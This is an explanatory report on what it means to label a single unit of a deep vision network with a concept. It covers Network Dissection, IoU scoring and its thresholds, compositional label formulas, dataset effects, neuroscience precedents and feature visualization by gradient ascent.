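# What Counts as the Concept of a Single Unit in a Deep Vision Network

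## What a unit is and what it means to give it a concept

A deep vision network is a program that turns an image into a prediction, such as "bedroom" or "airliner", by passing it through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the network's weights, the millions of numbers used in that arithmetic, by adjusting them until most predictions are correct. The network can therefore work well while its makers have little idea what the steps in between compute. One way to find out is to examine what each of the network's smallest parts, its units, responds to. Researchers give a unit a concept when they report that it "detects lamps" or "is a curve detector".

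A unit outputs numbers, so to judge whether such a report is true, we first have to decide which numbers count, on which images, and how closely they must follow the presence of lamps.

### From an image to an activation

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel, for red, green and blue. The simplest kind of unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives a toy example with inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. The ReLU function then replaces any negative sum with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged, so the unit outputs 0.666, which is its activation for this input. Another unit in the same toy layer has a sum of about −3.02, so its activation is 0.

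In a convolutional network, a unit applies a small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position of the image. This produces a grid of activations, the unit's activation map, with high values wherever the local pattern fits the filter. Units in the next layer apply their filters to these maps in the same way. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers call the whole map a "channel" and use "neuron" for a single position in it. In this report, a unit of a convolutional network means the whole channel.

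Between some layers the network shrinks the maps, typically by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Maps therefore get coarser with depth, while each position in them depends on more of the image. The part of the image that can affect the activation at one position is the unit's receptive field. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied a network whose first layer has 96 units with maps of 55 by 55 positions, and whose last convolutional stage has 256 units with maps of 6 by 6. In theory, the receptive field at that last stage is a square of 195 pixels a side. To measure the effective field, the part that matters in practice, they covered a small patch of an image, recorded how far the activation changed, and repeated this for about 5,000 patch positions per image. It was about 72 pixels a side. The convolutional layers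 are followed by a few layers of ordinary one-number units, the last of which gives a score for each category.

A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide. It turns each patch into a list of several hundred numbers, then adds information about the patch's position. In each layer, an attention step mixes into every patch's list a weighted share of the other patches' lists, with weights that depend on the lists' contents. A small network then processes each list separately. A unit is one entry in these lists, or one neuron of the small network, and it has an activation for every patch. Because attention can draw on any patch from the first layer on, a unit's receptive field is the whole image almost from the start.

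Many labelling methods need one number per image, so they pool a unit's activation map by taking its average or maximum. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) does this for convolutional units, and for transformers it uses a late layer that gives one number per unit. A faint response over a large area and an intense one over a small area can have the same average but very different maxima, and neither number shows where in the image the unit responded.

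### Concepts as functions

After pooling, a unit is a function f(x) from an image x to a number. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) also define a concept as a function, c(x), from images to the interval [0,1], whose value is the probability that the concept is present. For example, "lamp" has the value 1 for a photograph of a desk lamp, 0 for an empty beach, and perhaps 0.5 for a blurry image on which annotators disagree. The values can come from people who label the images or from a second model that estimates them.

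This notion of a concept is deliberately minimal. The philosopher Timo Freiesleben writes in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) that concepts sort things into those they apply to and those they do not, and that they enable whoever has them to perform certain tasks. The function c(x) captures only the sorting. It also treats two descriptions as one concept if they fit exactly the same images, even if their meanings differ.

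Labelling a unit is then a search. The researcher picks a concept set C, which lists the candidate labels, and a probing dataset, the images to run through the network. For every image the researcher records the unit's activation and the value of each candidate concept, then computes a similarity score between the two series of numbers. The label is the candidate with the highest score:

label of f = argmax, over all c in C, of sim(f, c)

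Yan and colleagues show that most existing methods fit this form and differ in what they use for sim. They also derive guarantees on how far a score from a finite dataset can be from the true score. The formula always returns a concept, even for a unit that matches none of them. *From Colors to Classes* (2025), a study of vision transformers, therefore sets a minimum score and leaves units below it without a label.

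### What the label depends on besides the unit

The researcher chooses the formula's concept set, dataset and similarity measure. Changing any one of them can change the label even when the network stays the same.

The concept a unit is given depends on which candidates are considered. Zaigrajew and colleagues start with the 1,000 category names of ImageNet, a standard image collection. A language model proposes more candidates, an image generator makes pictures of them, and each candidate's score is the unit's average activation on its pictures. One unit was labelled "pool table" from the original list, then relabelled "weightlifting" because those pictures activated it more. Older methods have little room for such corrections. Network Dissection, which Bau and others introduced in 2017, needs images on which annotators have already marked every candidate concept, so in practice its users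 are limited to one collection, Broden, and its fixed vocabulary. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) removes this restriction by using a model trained on images and text to judge how well any word fits any picture.

The dataset matters at least as much. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran Network Dissection on one scene-recognition network with two different parts of Broden. About half of the 123 units they compared got very different labels. Unit 239, for example, was labelled "pool-table" on one set of images and "horse" on the other. Some of these units may be polysemantic (responsive to several unrelated things), but the label from one dataset usually scored below the customary minimum on the other. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the labels differ because the datasets contain different things. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12.0% of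 the images in one and 0.5% in the other. They recommend probing a network with images like those it was trained on.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the similarity measure with a made-up set of six images, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pets" unit is on for only the first three. Precision is the share of the images switching the unit on that contain the concept. Recall is the share of the images containing the concept that switch the unit on. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that contain the concept and switch the unit on, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

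| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision cannot separate "pet" from the overly broad "animal", and recall cannot separate it from the overly narrow "dog" and "cat". Only IoU singles out "pet". (Oikarinen and colleagues use the names "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity.)

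Real units rarely match a concept this cleanly, and how good a label looks then also depends on the measure. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit labelled "airplane". Its strongly active regions overlap with the outlines of airplanes at an IoU of only 9.0%. Yet a cut-off on its peak activation separates airplane photographs from photographs of other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Each figure alone would give a reader a very different opinion of the label, though the two tests used different images as well as different measures.

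### Why a wrong label matters

People make decisions based on unit labels. Yan and colleagues imagine a model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. One of its units responds to markings that one hospital puts on its images, but is labelled "lung opacity", a term for cloudy patches that can indicate infection. A doctor who reads an explanation attributing a prediction to this unit will believe the model has found something in the lungs, and may treat the patient accordingly.

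An ordinary check could miss this. Suppose most of the probing images with cloudy lungs came from the hospital with the markings. The functions for "lung opacity" and "hospital marking" would then take nearly the same values across the dataset, and any similarity measure could barely distinguish them. Testing the unit on images from a second hospital, or on an image edited to remove the marking, could tell them apart.

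### An invented lamp unit

An invented example lets us compare different views of a unit's concept on the same unit. A probing dataset has 10,000 images, 100 of which contain a lamp. The unit is strongly active on 60 images, 50 of which contain lamps. It is weakly active on 400 more, which show other bright round things such as full moons, headlights and white plates. It is inactive on all the remaining images, including the other 50 that contain lamps.

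In a dataset of 10,000 images, 100 of which contain lamps, a unit is strongly active on 60 images, and 50 of those contain lamps. If only strong activity counts as "on", the label "lamp" has a precision of 50/60, or 83%, a recall of 50% and an IoU of 50/110, or 45%. That precision is high, given that lamps appear in only 1% of the images. If weak activity also counts, the unit is on for 460 images, still including only 50 with lamps, so precision drops to about 11% and IoU to about 10%. Accuracy doesn't help to identify the concept, because lamps are rare and the unit is usually off. At the high threshold, "lamp" matches the unit on 9,940 images, but so would "submarine" if the dataset contained no submarines.

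Six views of what fixes a unit's concept would describe this unit as follows.

- On the view that the concept is the image region the unit marks out, it is "lamp" if the strongly active parts of the activation map cover lamps better than they cover anything else in the concept set.
- Someone who looks for the image that excites the unit most might, by optimising the pixels, arrive at a glowing disc with no stand or shade, and would take that pattern to be the concept.
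- The strongest real examples mostly share a lamp, so by that standard the concept is "lamp".
- If the unit measures closeness to a typical case, its concept is a typical round, lit lamp, and the moon excites it weakly because the moon is a poor match.
- A concept that must cover the whole range of activity has to account for the 400 weak responses, which makes it something like "bright round thing, especially a lamp".
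- If use in the network decides, the concept is "lamp" only if switching the unit off harms the predictions for which lamps are evidence, such as "bedroom".

All six could be accurate about the same unit. They disagree about which of its properties the word "concept" should refer to.

### Where the question comes from

Neuroscientists met the problem first. In his Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) recalls developing a tungsten microelectrode in the 1950s. He and Torsten Wiesel used such electrodes to record from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. They tried light and dark spots, to no effect. *The life of the cortical column* (Haueis, 2016) recounts that in 1958, after several hours on one cell, they inserted a glass slide with a black dot on it and the cell began firing furiously. The cell was responding to the thin moving shadow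 cast by the edge of the glass, a line at a particular angle, and not to the dot. In present terms, their probing dataset had lacked the right concept until they added it by accident.

If some cells respond to edges, perhaps others further along respond to whole objects, or to one person. *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) traces the name "grandmother cell" to a joke Jerome Lettvin told in a 1969 lecture, about a surgeon who cured a patient's obsession by removing the cells that encoded his mother, and then moved on to "grandmother cells". The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had already proposed something similar in earnest, under the name "gnostic units". Hubel doubted that a grandmother cell existed but had no good alternative. Barwich argues that the idea was never clear enough to test properly. For example, it was unclear whether the cell would respond to any grandmother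 or only one's own, and whether it would respond only to the sight of her or also to the smell of her house.

Recordings from epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes later gave the idea some support but raised the same difficulty. *Perceptual and contextual awareness*, a review of such work, describes a neuron that fired to seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to none of 80 pictures of other people, animals and places. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the neuron also fired to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, and stayed quiet when Aniston stood next to Brad Pitt. "Jennifer Aniston" was therefore not quite the right label, and 80 comparison pictures had not been enough to show this. Opinion on these cells remains divided. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, which draws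 on 1,415 neurons, treats "concept neurons" as established, while Feucht and Bau point out that Gabriel Kreiman, who co-wrote the original Aniston paper, has come to doubt this line of research. Work on artificial networks still makes the comparison, and *ConceptTracer* (2026) links the search for single-concept units directly to the grandmother cell.

Zhou and colleagues cite 2013 work in which Quoc Le reported that units in an artificial network had learned to detect objects without any labels. They then found many more such units in a network trained on 2.4 million images to recognise 205 kinds of scene, without labels for the objects in them. Crowd workers looked at the 60 images that activated each unit most strongly and named what they had in common. Of the 256 units in the last convolutional stage, 15 detected buildings, 9 detected people and 6 detected lamps, each a different type.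 Another 115 detected no object. The number of units that detected an object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling one kind of scene from another (0.84) than with how often it appeared in scenes (0.54).

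## The view that a unit's concept is the image region it marks out

In 2014, crowd workers named each unit by looking at the 60 images that activated it most. This is slow for a network with thousands of units, and it ignores how the unit behaves on every other image. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the workers with a calculation in *Network Dissection*. They treat each unit as if it were meant to outline every instance of some concept, and look for the concept whose outlines it matches best. On this view, a unit detects lamps if the regions where it is strongly active match the regions people have marked as lamps.

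Looking at where a unit is active, rather than only at which images activate it, can help separate concepts that often appear together. Suppose a unit is active on most photographs of bedrooms. One number per image isn't enough to tell whether it responds to the lamp, the bed or the curtains, since most bedrooms contain all three. But if the high values in the activation map lie on the pillows, "lamp" gets a poor score no matter how many of the images contain a lamp. The score also covers the whole probing dataset, so each lamp the unit misses and each moon it marks by mistake counts against the label "lamp". Researchers also fix the candidate concepts and the scoring rule before they look at any unit, which leaves less room for seeing what they hope to see.

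There is some evidence that location makes labels more stable. Yan and colleagues drew 100 random resamples of one probing dataset and used each one to label units of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. Network Dissection's labels changed less between resamples than those of CLIP-Dissect, which matches words to whole images and produced labels such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". They suggest that location is the reason. However, resampling one dataset is a milder test than switching datasets, which changed many labels for Ramaswamy and colleagues.

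### From annotated pixels to a label

The method needs images whose pixels are already labelled. Bau and colleagues built such a dataset, Broden (short for "broadly and densely labelled"), by merging five existing collections. They combined synonyms, ignored distinctions such as "left" and "top", and kept only concepts with at least ten images. These concepts fall into six categories. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

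| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept | What a label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | whole image |
| Object | 584 | 491 | region |
| Part | 234 | 854 | region |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | region |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | single pixels, named by a program |

For a unit k, the procedure then has six steps.

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation maps.
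2. Gather the activations from all positions of all images, and find the activation threshold T_k that only 0.5% of them exceed. In symbols, P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005, where a_k is the unit's activation.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the annotated image, using interpolation to fill in the values between the original positions.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches T_k. The marked pixels form a yes-or-no mask, M_k(x), for image x.
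5. Compare these masks with the annotated masks L_c(x) of every concept c, and compute one score for each concept over the whole dataset: IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|.
6. Take the concept with the highest score as the label, provided the score is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, keep only the top one.

Step 5 sums over images before dividing, so a large lamp counts for more than a small one. The sums include only images with annotations in the concept's category. A texture, for example, is scored only on images with texture labels.

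The threshold in step 2 is strict. The copy of Broden used in *From Colors to Classes* has 63,305 images. A unit with a 6 by 6 activation map would produce about 2.28 million activations on them, of which the top 11,400 count as "on". If each image with any "on" activations had six, the unit would be on in about 1,900 images, or 3% of the dataset.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the same work, explain why they wanted a strict threshold. They tried several thresholds on a unit that responds to paintings and another that responds to horses. At the strict threshold the two units had different labels, but at a loose one the best match for both was the colour brown. The label therefore describes only the top of a unit's range of activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional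 Explanations* (2023) introduced a method that divides this range into several bands and labels each one.

### What a score of 0.04 amounts to

Freiesleben objects that an IoU threshold of 0.04 is surprisingly low and that Bau and colleagues give no reason for it. He points out that even their best examples reach an IoU of only about 0.30. He concludes that representing a concept must mean more than "highlighting the same regions in 4% of cases".

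Whether 0.04 is low depends on what scores are possible. Let a be the share of all pixels where the unit is on, c the share that the concept covers, and p the share of the unit's active pixels that lie inside the concept, which is its precision measured in pixels. Then

IoU = pa / (a + c − pa)

For example, if a unit is active on 0.5% of all pixels and a concept covers 5% of all pixels, the IoU can be at most 0.5/5, or 0.10, which happens when every active pixel lies inside the concept. If the unit is active at random places, about 5% of its active pixels fall inside the concept and the IoU is about 0.005. To reach an IoU of 0.04, about 42% of the active pixels must lie inside the concept, more than eight times the share expected by chance.

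The same calculation for concepts of other sizes, still with a unit that is on for 0.5% of pixels, gives the following.

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | IoU by chance | Share of active pixels that must lie inside the concept to reach 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.001 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.003 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.003 | 12% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.005 | 42% |
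| 12.5% | 0.04 | 0.005 | 100% |

So for the concept that covers 5% of pixels, a score of 0.04 means that the unit marks about 4% of the concept's total area (its recall), not that the unit and the concept agree in 4% of cases. The unit could not have marked more than 10%, because step 2 lets it be on for so few pixels. The same limit affects the best examples, where an IoU of 0.30 with a concept that covers 1.5% of pixels requires 92% of the active pixels to lie inside the concept.

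Part of the objection still holds, however. For a concept that covers 0.5% of pixels, a unit can pass while 92% of its active area lies outside the concept. That is still about 15 times better than chance, but few people would call the unit a detector on that evidence alone. Some of the active area falls outside because the activation map is coarse. One position of a 6 by 6 map spans about 37 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide, so a patch of activation around a small lamp must also cover some of the wall behind it. The "airplane" unit described earlier also shows that a unit can outline an object badly and still separate images that contain it from images that don't. At the other end of the table, a concept that covers more than 12.5% of pixels can never pass, even if every active pixel lies inside it.

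The cutoff score for matching a unit to a concept also matters less for Bau and colleagues' purpose, which was to compare networks by how many distinct concepts a layer's units match. Moving the cutoff changed the counts but not the order of the networks. They also replaced the units of one layer with random mixtures of those units, to test whether single units match concepts better than arbitrary combinations do, and the count fell by 80%. But a cutoff that is good enough for ranking networks doesn't establish what any one unit detects. To judge that, a reader needs the unit's own score and the size of the concept.

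Freiesleben also says that only a small fraction of units pass, even in the network with the most matches. Freiesleben adds that only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit, while as many as 37 units match "airplane". Arithmetic about IoU does not answer this objection. But the share of units that pass may vary a good deal between networks. In a smaller network of the same family, trained on scenes, the 512 units of the last convolutional layer have an average best score of 0.059.

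### Whether people accept the labels

Bau and colleagues tested their labels on AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers, trained here to recognise 205 kinds of scene. People had written phrases for its units in 2014, and the test kept only the units whose phrase raters agreed was a good fit. For each of these units, raters saw a phrase and 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted. They judged whether the phrase described most of the patches, without knowing whether it came from a person or from Network Dissection.

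The table gives the results by layer, along with Zhou and colleagues' count of the kinds of concept involved.

| Layer | Units with an agreed meaning | Of these, colours and textures | Of these, objects and parts | Human phrase accepted | Network Dissection label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 55 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 98 | 22 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 108 | 122 | 83% | 54% |
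| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 91 | 144 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 35 | 130 | 91% | 71% |

In the last layer, Network Dissection's labels compare fairly well with people's, and for some kinds of concept they are as good. Raters accepted 86% of its scene labels and 81% of the human ones. For textures, they accepted 39% of its labels and 96% of the human ones. Some of the disagreements were about how to describe a pattern. For example, Network Dissection labelled one unit "crosswalk", while people described it as "horizontal lines".

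The 71% success rate applies only to the units that people could describe. It leaves out about a quarter of the last layer. The raters also saw only the patches that activated each unit most, so they could tell whether "lamp" described those patches, but not whether the unit stayed inactive on everything else or how many lamps it missed.

The shift from colours and textures in the early layers to objects and parts in the later ones fits how a convolutional network is built, since later units receive information from larger areas of the image. The shift also depends on Broden's vocabulary, which has no names for edges at particular angles, though many units in early layers respond to them. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that Broden's colours and textures suit only a minority of the first layer's units.

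Vision transformers offer a better test of the pattern, because their units can draw on the whole image almost from the start and nothing in the design forces simple concepts to come first. *From Colors to Classes* labelled the units in all 12 layers of four such networks. It used Broden's images without the annotated regions, and used CLIP-Dissect to choose labels from a list of 20,000 common English words. Colours were the main category in the first layer, where 19 units in one network were labelled "green". By the last layer colours had almost vanished, and most labels were objects, animals and plants. The order therefore holds under a different labelling method and in a different kind of network, although a list of common words, too, has few names for edges.

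### Formulas instead of single words

Even the best single-word label on the list often fits a unit poorly. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, keep the regions and the IoU score but allow labels that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. One of their units has the label "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The label's mask is easy to compute from Broden's masks by taking every pixel marked "water" or "river" and removing those marked "blue".

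There are too many formulas to try them all. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, put an exhaustive search at 2.8 × 10^14 operations. Mu and Andreas therefore use beam search. They score each concept on its own and keep the best ten. They then combine each of those with every concept in every permitted way, score the results, and again keep the best ten, repeating this until the formulas reach a maximum length.

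They applied this to the 512 units of the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, trained to recognise scenes. The average IoU was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, an increase of 68%. For some units, the longer label suggests a different concept. Network Dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The score rises to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten. The ten-concept formula includes pitches, baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds, but excludes football fields. A person would probably summarise it as "sports field", which they would not have guessed from "bullring".

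Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and their ten-concept formulas by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination and the other 31% were polysemantic. Ten of the meaningful units had a label of the form "this but not that", like the water unit.

Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021) object in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* that formulas are selected and evaluated with the same measure, so longer formulas score higher by design. In four networks, formulas of up to three concepts had a higher IoU than single concepts for 99.8% to 100% of units.

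A way of writing IoU that La Rosa and Gilpin use makes it clear why. Call an active pixel that the formula covers a hit, and a covered pixel where the unit is off an extra. Then

IoU = hits / (active pixels + extras)

If we add a concept with OR, the IoU rises whenever the ratio of new hits to new extras is greater than the current IoU. At an IoU of 0.05, one new hit for every 19 new extras is enough. That is about ten times better than chance for a unit that is on for 0.5% of pixels, but with more than a thousand concepts to choose from, one of them will usually do that well. The bullring formula probably gained most of its length because tennis courts and baseball fields activate the unit. A later term in another formula may have been only slightly better than adding no term, and we can't distinguish these cases from the rise in IoU alone.

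Makinwa and colleagues propose a different measure for grading, Detection Accuracy:

Detection Accuracy = images where the unit is on somewhere within the concept / images that contain the concept

This measure is a form of recall that counts images rather than pixels, so the score doesn't depend on how much of each lamp the unit covers. The invented lamp unit would score 50% if its activity touches the lamp in each of the 50 lamp images that activate it. By this measure, single concepts score higher than three-concept formulas for 56% of units in ResNet-18, 54% in ResNet-50, 56% in DenseNet-161 and 38% in AlexNet.

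This is a useful warning about IoU, but it doesn't show that the short labels are right. Recall has the opposite bias. If two concepts never appear in the same image, the Detection Accuracy of "A OR B" lies between those of A and B, so the better single concept scores higher than the combination. For example, recall did not distinguish "pet" from "dog" for the "pets" unit of Oikarinen and colleagues.

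Makinwa and colleagues found this bias in their own results. When they used Detection Accuracy to pick each unit's label from the search, 438 of ResNet-18's 512 units got a single concept. For images where a unit was on and its concept was present, they compared the unit's Detection Accuracy with how often the network classified those images correctly. The correlation across units was 0.36, down from 0.49 with ordinary three-concept formulas. The correlation was highest, at 0.53, when they used Detection Accuracy only to decide when to stop adding concepts. Choosing the terms by IoU and limiting their number by recall seems sensible, though the evidence comes from one network.

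Beam search can also miss the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin devised a search that is guaranteed to find it, but it takes about 96 minutes per unit on Broden, compared with about two minutes for the fastest beam searches. The beam search had missed the best formula for 9% of units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. The best formulas scored only slightly higher, with the average IoU for the affected ResNet units rising from 0.073 to 0.077.

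A different search can change a label's meaning without changing its score. Beam search labelled one unit "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. But no image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room, so that part of the label is unsupported. The new search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has exactly the same IoU because both formulas cover the same pixels in this dataset. They would differ only on an image of a ball pit in a dining room, so we cannot choose between them by matching regions without such an image.

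### When the vocabulary lacks the right concept

An early layer of InceptionV1, a convolutional network that recognises objects, has a unit that seems to detect whiskers pointing to the left. The unit's best match among Broden's concepts is "cat".

This can happen because of how IoU is calculated. Whiskers are on cats, so nearly every pixel where the unit is on could lie inside a region marked "cat", which gives a precision close to 100%. If cats cover 1% of pixels and the unit is on for 0.5%, the IoU could be as high as 0.50, far above the cutoff and better than the scores of most units with accurate labels. The unit's actual match was weak, as it was for many other units in that layer that seem to detect curves or boundaries but whose best match is some object. A low score is a sign that something is wrong, but we can't tell from it whether the right concept is a part of the cat, something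 that often appears with cats, or something else.

Zhou and colleagues list gaps of this kind among the biases of their method. Broden has no entry for the corner of a room, so a unit that detects corners perfectly will get either no label or a wrong one. A unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools will score poorly on "chair" and may not count as a detector. Formulas help only if the missing concept can be built from others. Mu and Andreas found a unit with the label "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, which Broden has no label for, so the formula picks out many of the right pixels without stating the concept.

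A unit can also get a high score for a concept that has nothing to do with the network's task. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, examined a network trained to tell bird species apart, using annotated photographs of ordinary scenes. The best matches included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. The first is higher than the best score Freiesleben complained about. The unit does mark out pool tables in those photographs, so a strict supporter of the region view would have to accept the label, but the label doesn't help explain how the network recognises a bird. Even a high IoU is therefore informative about a unit's concept only if the probing dataset resembles the images the network is meant to handle.

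### How researchers use the method now

La Rosa and Gilpin instead use a second model to annotate the images. The user enters any list of concepts, and a segmentation model, which assigns a concept to every pixel, finds them in any collection of images. The rest of the procedure stays the same. If the labels look wrong, the user can extend the list and run it again. For example, one unit seemed to respond to shop windows but was labeled "trade name" because the original annotations had no concept for shop windows. Once the user added the missing concept, the new label had a higher IoU. Adding a wrong concept does no harm in principle, because the search won't select it if it overlaps less with the unit's activity than another concept does.

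On scene photographs that people had already annotated, the machine-made masks gave about the same scores as the human ones. For the strongest activations, the average IoU was 0.079 with the model's masks and 0.070 with the human ones. The labels differed more, and the two versions shared only 56% of their concepts for those activations. Some differences were trivial, such as "CD player" and "video player" for what was probably the same object. In other cases, neither vocabulary had a word for the pattern.

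For the bird network, La Rosa and Gilpin could use photographs of birds and a list of species, colours and body parts. They asked 100 people to rate the labels from 1 to 5. The bird labels averaged 4.30 for relevance to the task, and the labels based on ordinary scenes averaged 1.51. The scores for how well the labels matched the active regions were much closer, at 3.32 and 3.17. The bird labels were more useful mainly because they came from suitable images and vocabulary.

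Most of this work still concerns convolutional networks. *CoSy* (2024), which compares methods of labelling units, describes region-based methods as applicable mainly to convolutional units. La Rosa and Gilpin, in their paper on optimal formulas (revised May 2026), leave transformers to future work and still treat a unit with an IoU below 0.04 as having no interpretation.

A transformer can supply something like an activation map, since each unit has one activation for every patch. Yan and colleagues extend Network Dissection to transformers by mapping these activations back to their patches. With patches 16 pixels wide, an image 224 pixels wide gives a grid of 14 by 14, finer than the final maps of many convolutional networks. But attention mixes information between patches, so a unit may be active at a patch of wall because of a lamp across the room. The region it marks out would then be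 the wrong place to look for its concept. Convolutional units with large receptive fields have the same problem to a lesser degree.

The name "network dissection" is now also used for work that involves no image regions. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses it for sorting units into groups such as "dog", "insect" and "food" after they have been labeled by comparison with text descriptions. A recent paper that reports dissecting a network may therefore not involve comparing the units' activity with a mask, so this is worth checking.

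## The view that a unit's concept is the image that excites it most

Matching regions works only for concepts on a list, which is why the whisker unit was labelled "cat". Another approach, which needs neither a list nor annotated images, searches for the image that activates the unit most and takes whatever appears in that image to be the unit's concept.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) make the best-known case for this view in *Feature Visualization*. Photographs of dogs' eyes nearly always show dogs' faces too, so the photographs that activate a unit most may all show faces even if the unit responds only to eyes. A search that starts from random noise makes only changes that raise the activation. If the rest of the face doesn't affect the unit, the search should leave it out. The finished image should therefore show what causes the unit to respond, without the things that merely appear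 alongside it. For the invented lamp unit, the search could produce a bare glowing disc, even though nearly every lamp in the dataset has a stand and a shade.

### How the search works

Let f(x) be the unit's activation on an image x, and R(x) a penalty that is large for unnatural-looking images. The search looks for

x* = argmax, over all images x, of f(x) − λR(x)

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. Erhan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009 with hardly any penalty.

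For every pixel, we can calculate how much the unit's activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Together, these numbers are the gradient. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, but this search keeps the weights fixed and repeatedly changes the image by a small step in the direction of the gradient.

The toy unit from Feucht and Bau has inputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. For a unit this simple, the gradient is the list of weights. Adding a tenth of it to the inputs gives 0.234, 0.398 and 0.701, and the activation rises from 0.666 to 0.780. In a deep network, the gradient changes after every step, so the search takes much longer. Olah and colleagues used 2,560 steps per image.

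For a convolutional unit, the researcher must also choose which positions' activations to maximise. Olah and colleagues mostly used the whole channel. Repeating a pattern wherever there is room increases the channel's total activation, which is probably one reason many of these images look like wallpaper.

### Why the first results are noise

Without a penalty, the search produces an image full of fine, meaningless speckle that nevertheless activates the unit strongly. Photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible images, and nothing restricts the search to pixel combinations that a camera might record. Olah and colleagues connect these patterns to adversarial examples, images with small alterations that cause a network to misclassify them, and say that nobody fully understands why the patterns form. Part of the cause seems to be how networks shrink their activation maps. Some pixels influence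 more of the later activations than their neighbours do, so the gradient has a checkerboard pattern, and each step of the search adds a little of it to the image.

The simplest remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or to blur the image slightly at each step. This removes speckle, but it also removes real edges, which is a problem if the unit detects edges.

Random shifts instead require the search to find an image that activates the unit well on average across small changes. Before each step, Olah and colleagues moved the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5% and rotated it by up to 5 degrees. Speckle that depends on the exact alignment of pixels stops activating the unit when the image moves, so the search favors patterns that remain recognizable, such as a dog's face.

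A third remedy is to have the search adjust waves instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of waves, with slow waves for broad areas of light and dark and fast waves for fine detail. The search first rescales the waves so that the slow ones change more easily. The best possible image is still the same, but gradient ascent takes a different route and tends to stop at a less noisy image.

The strongest remedy is to train an image generator on photographs and search only among the pictures it can make. These look the most realistic, but if the result is a lamp with a shade, we can't tell whether the unit responds to shades or the generator just produces lamps with shades.

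Olah and colleagues place these options on a scale from unrestricted search, which returns noise, to photographs from a dataset, which contain misleading correlations. Each remedy makes the image easier to recognise by moving it towards the photographs, but gives up some of the reason for optimising, which was to separate what causes the unit to respond from what only correlates with those causes.

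### Units with several kinds of preferred image

A single image can also suggest too narrow a concept. For one unit, the search returned a picture with two eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then optimised several images together, with a reward for differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, but all shared the texture of fur. In photographs, the unit also responded to a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur, which supports the view that its concept is fur texture.

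To measure how different two images are, they record how strongly each pair of units in a layer is active at the same positions:

G_ij = Σ a_i a_j, summed over all positions

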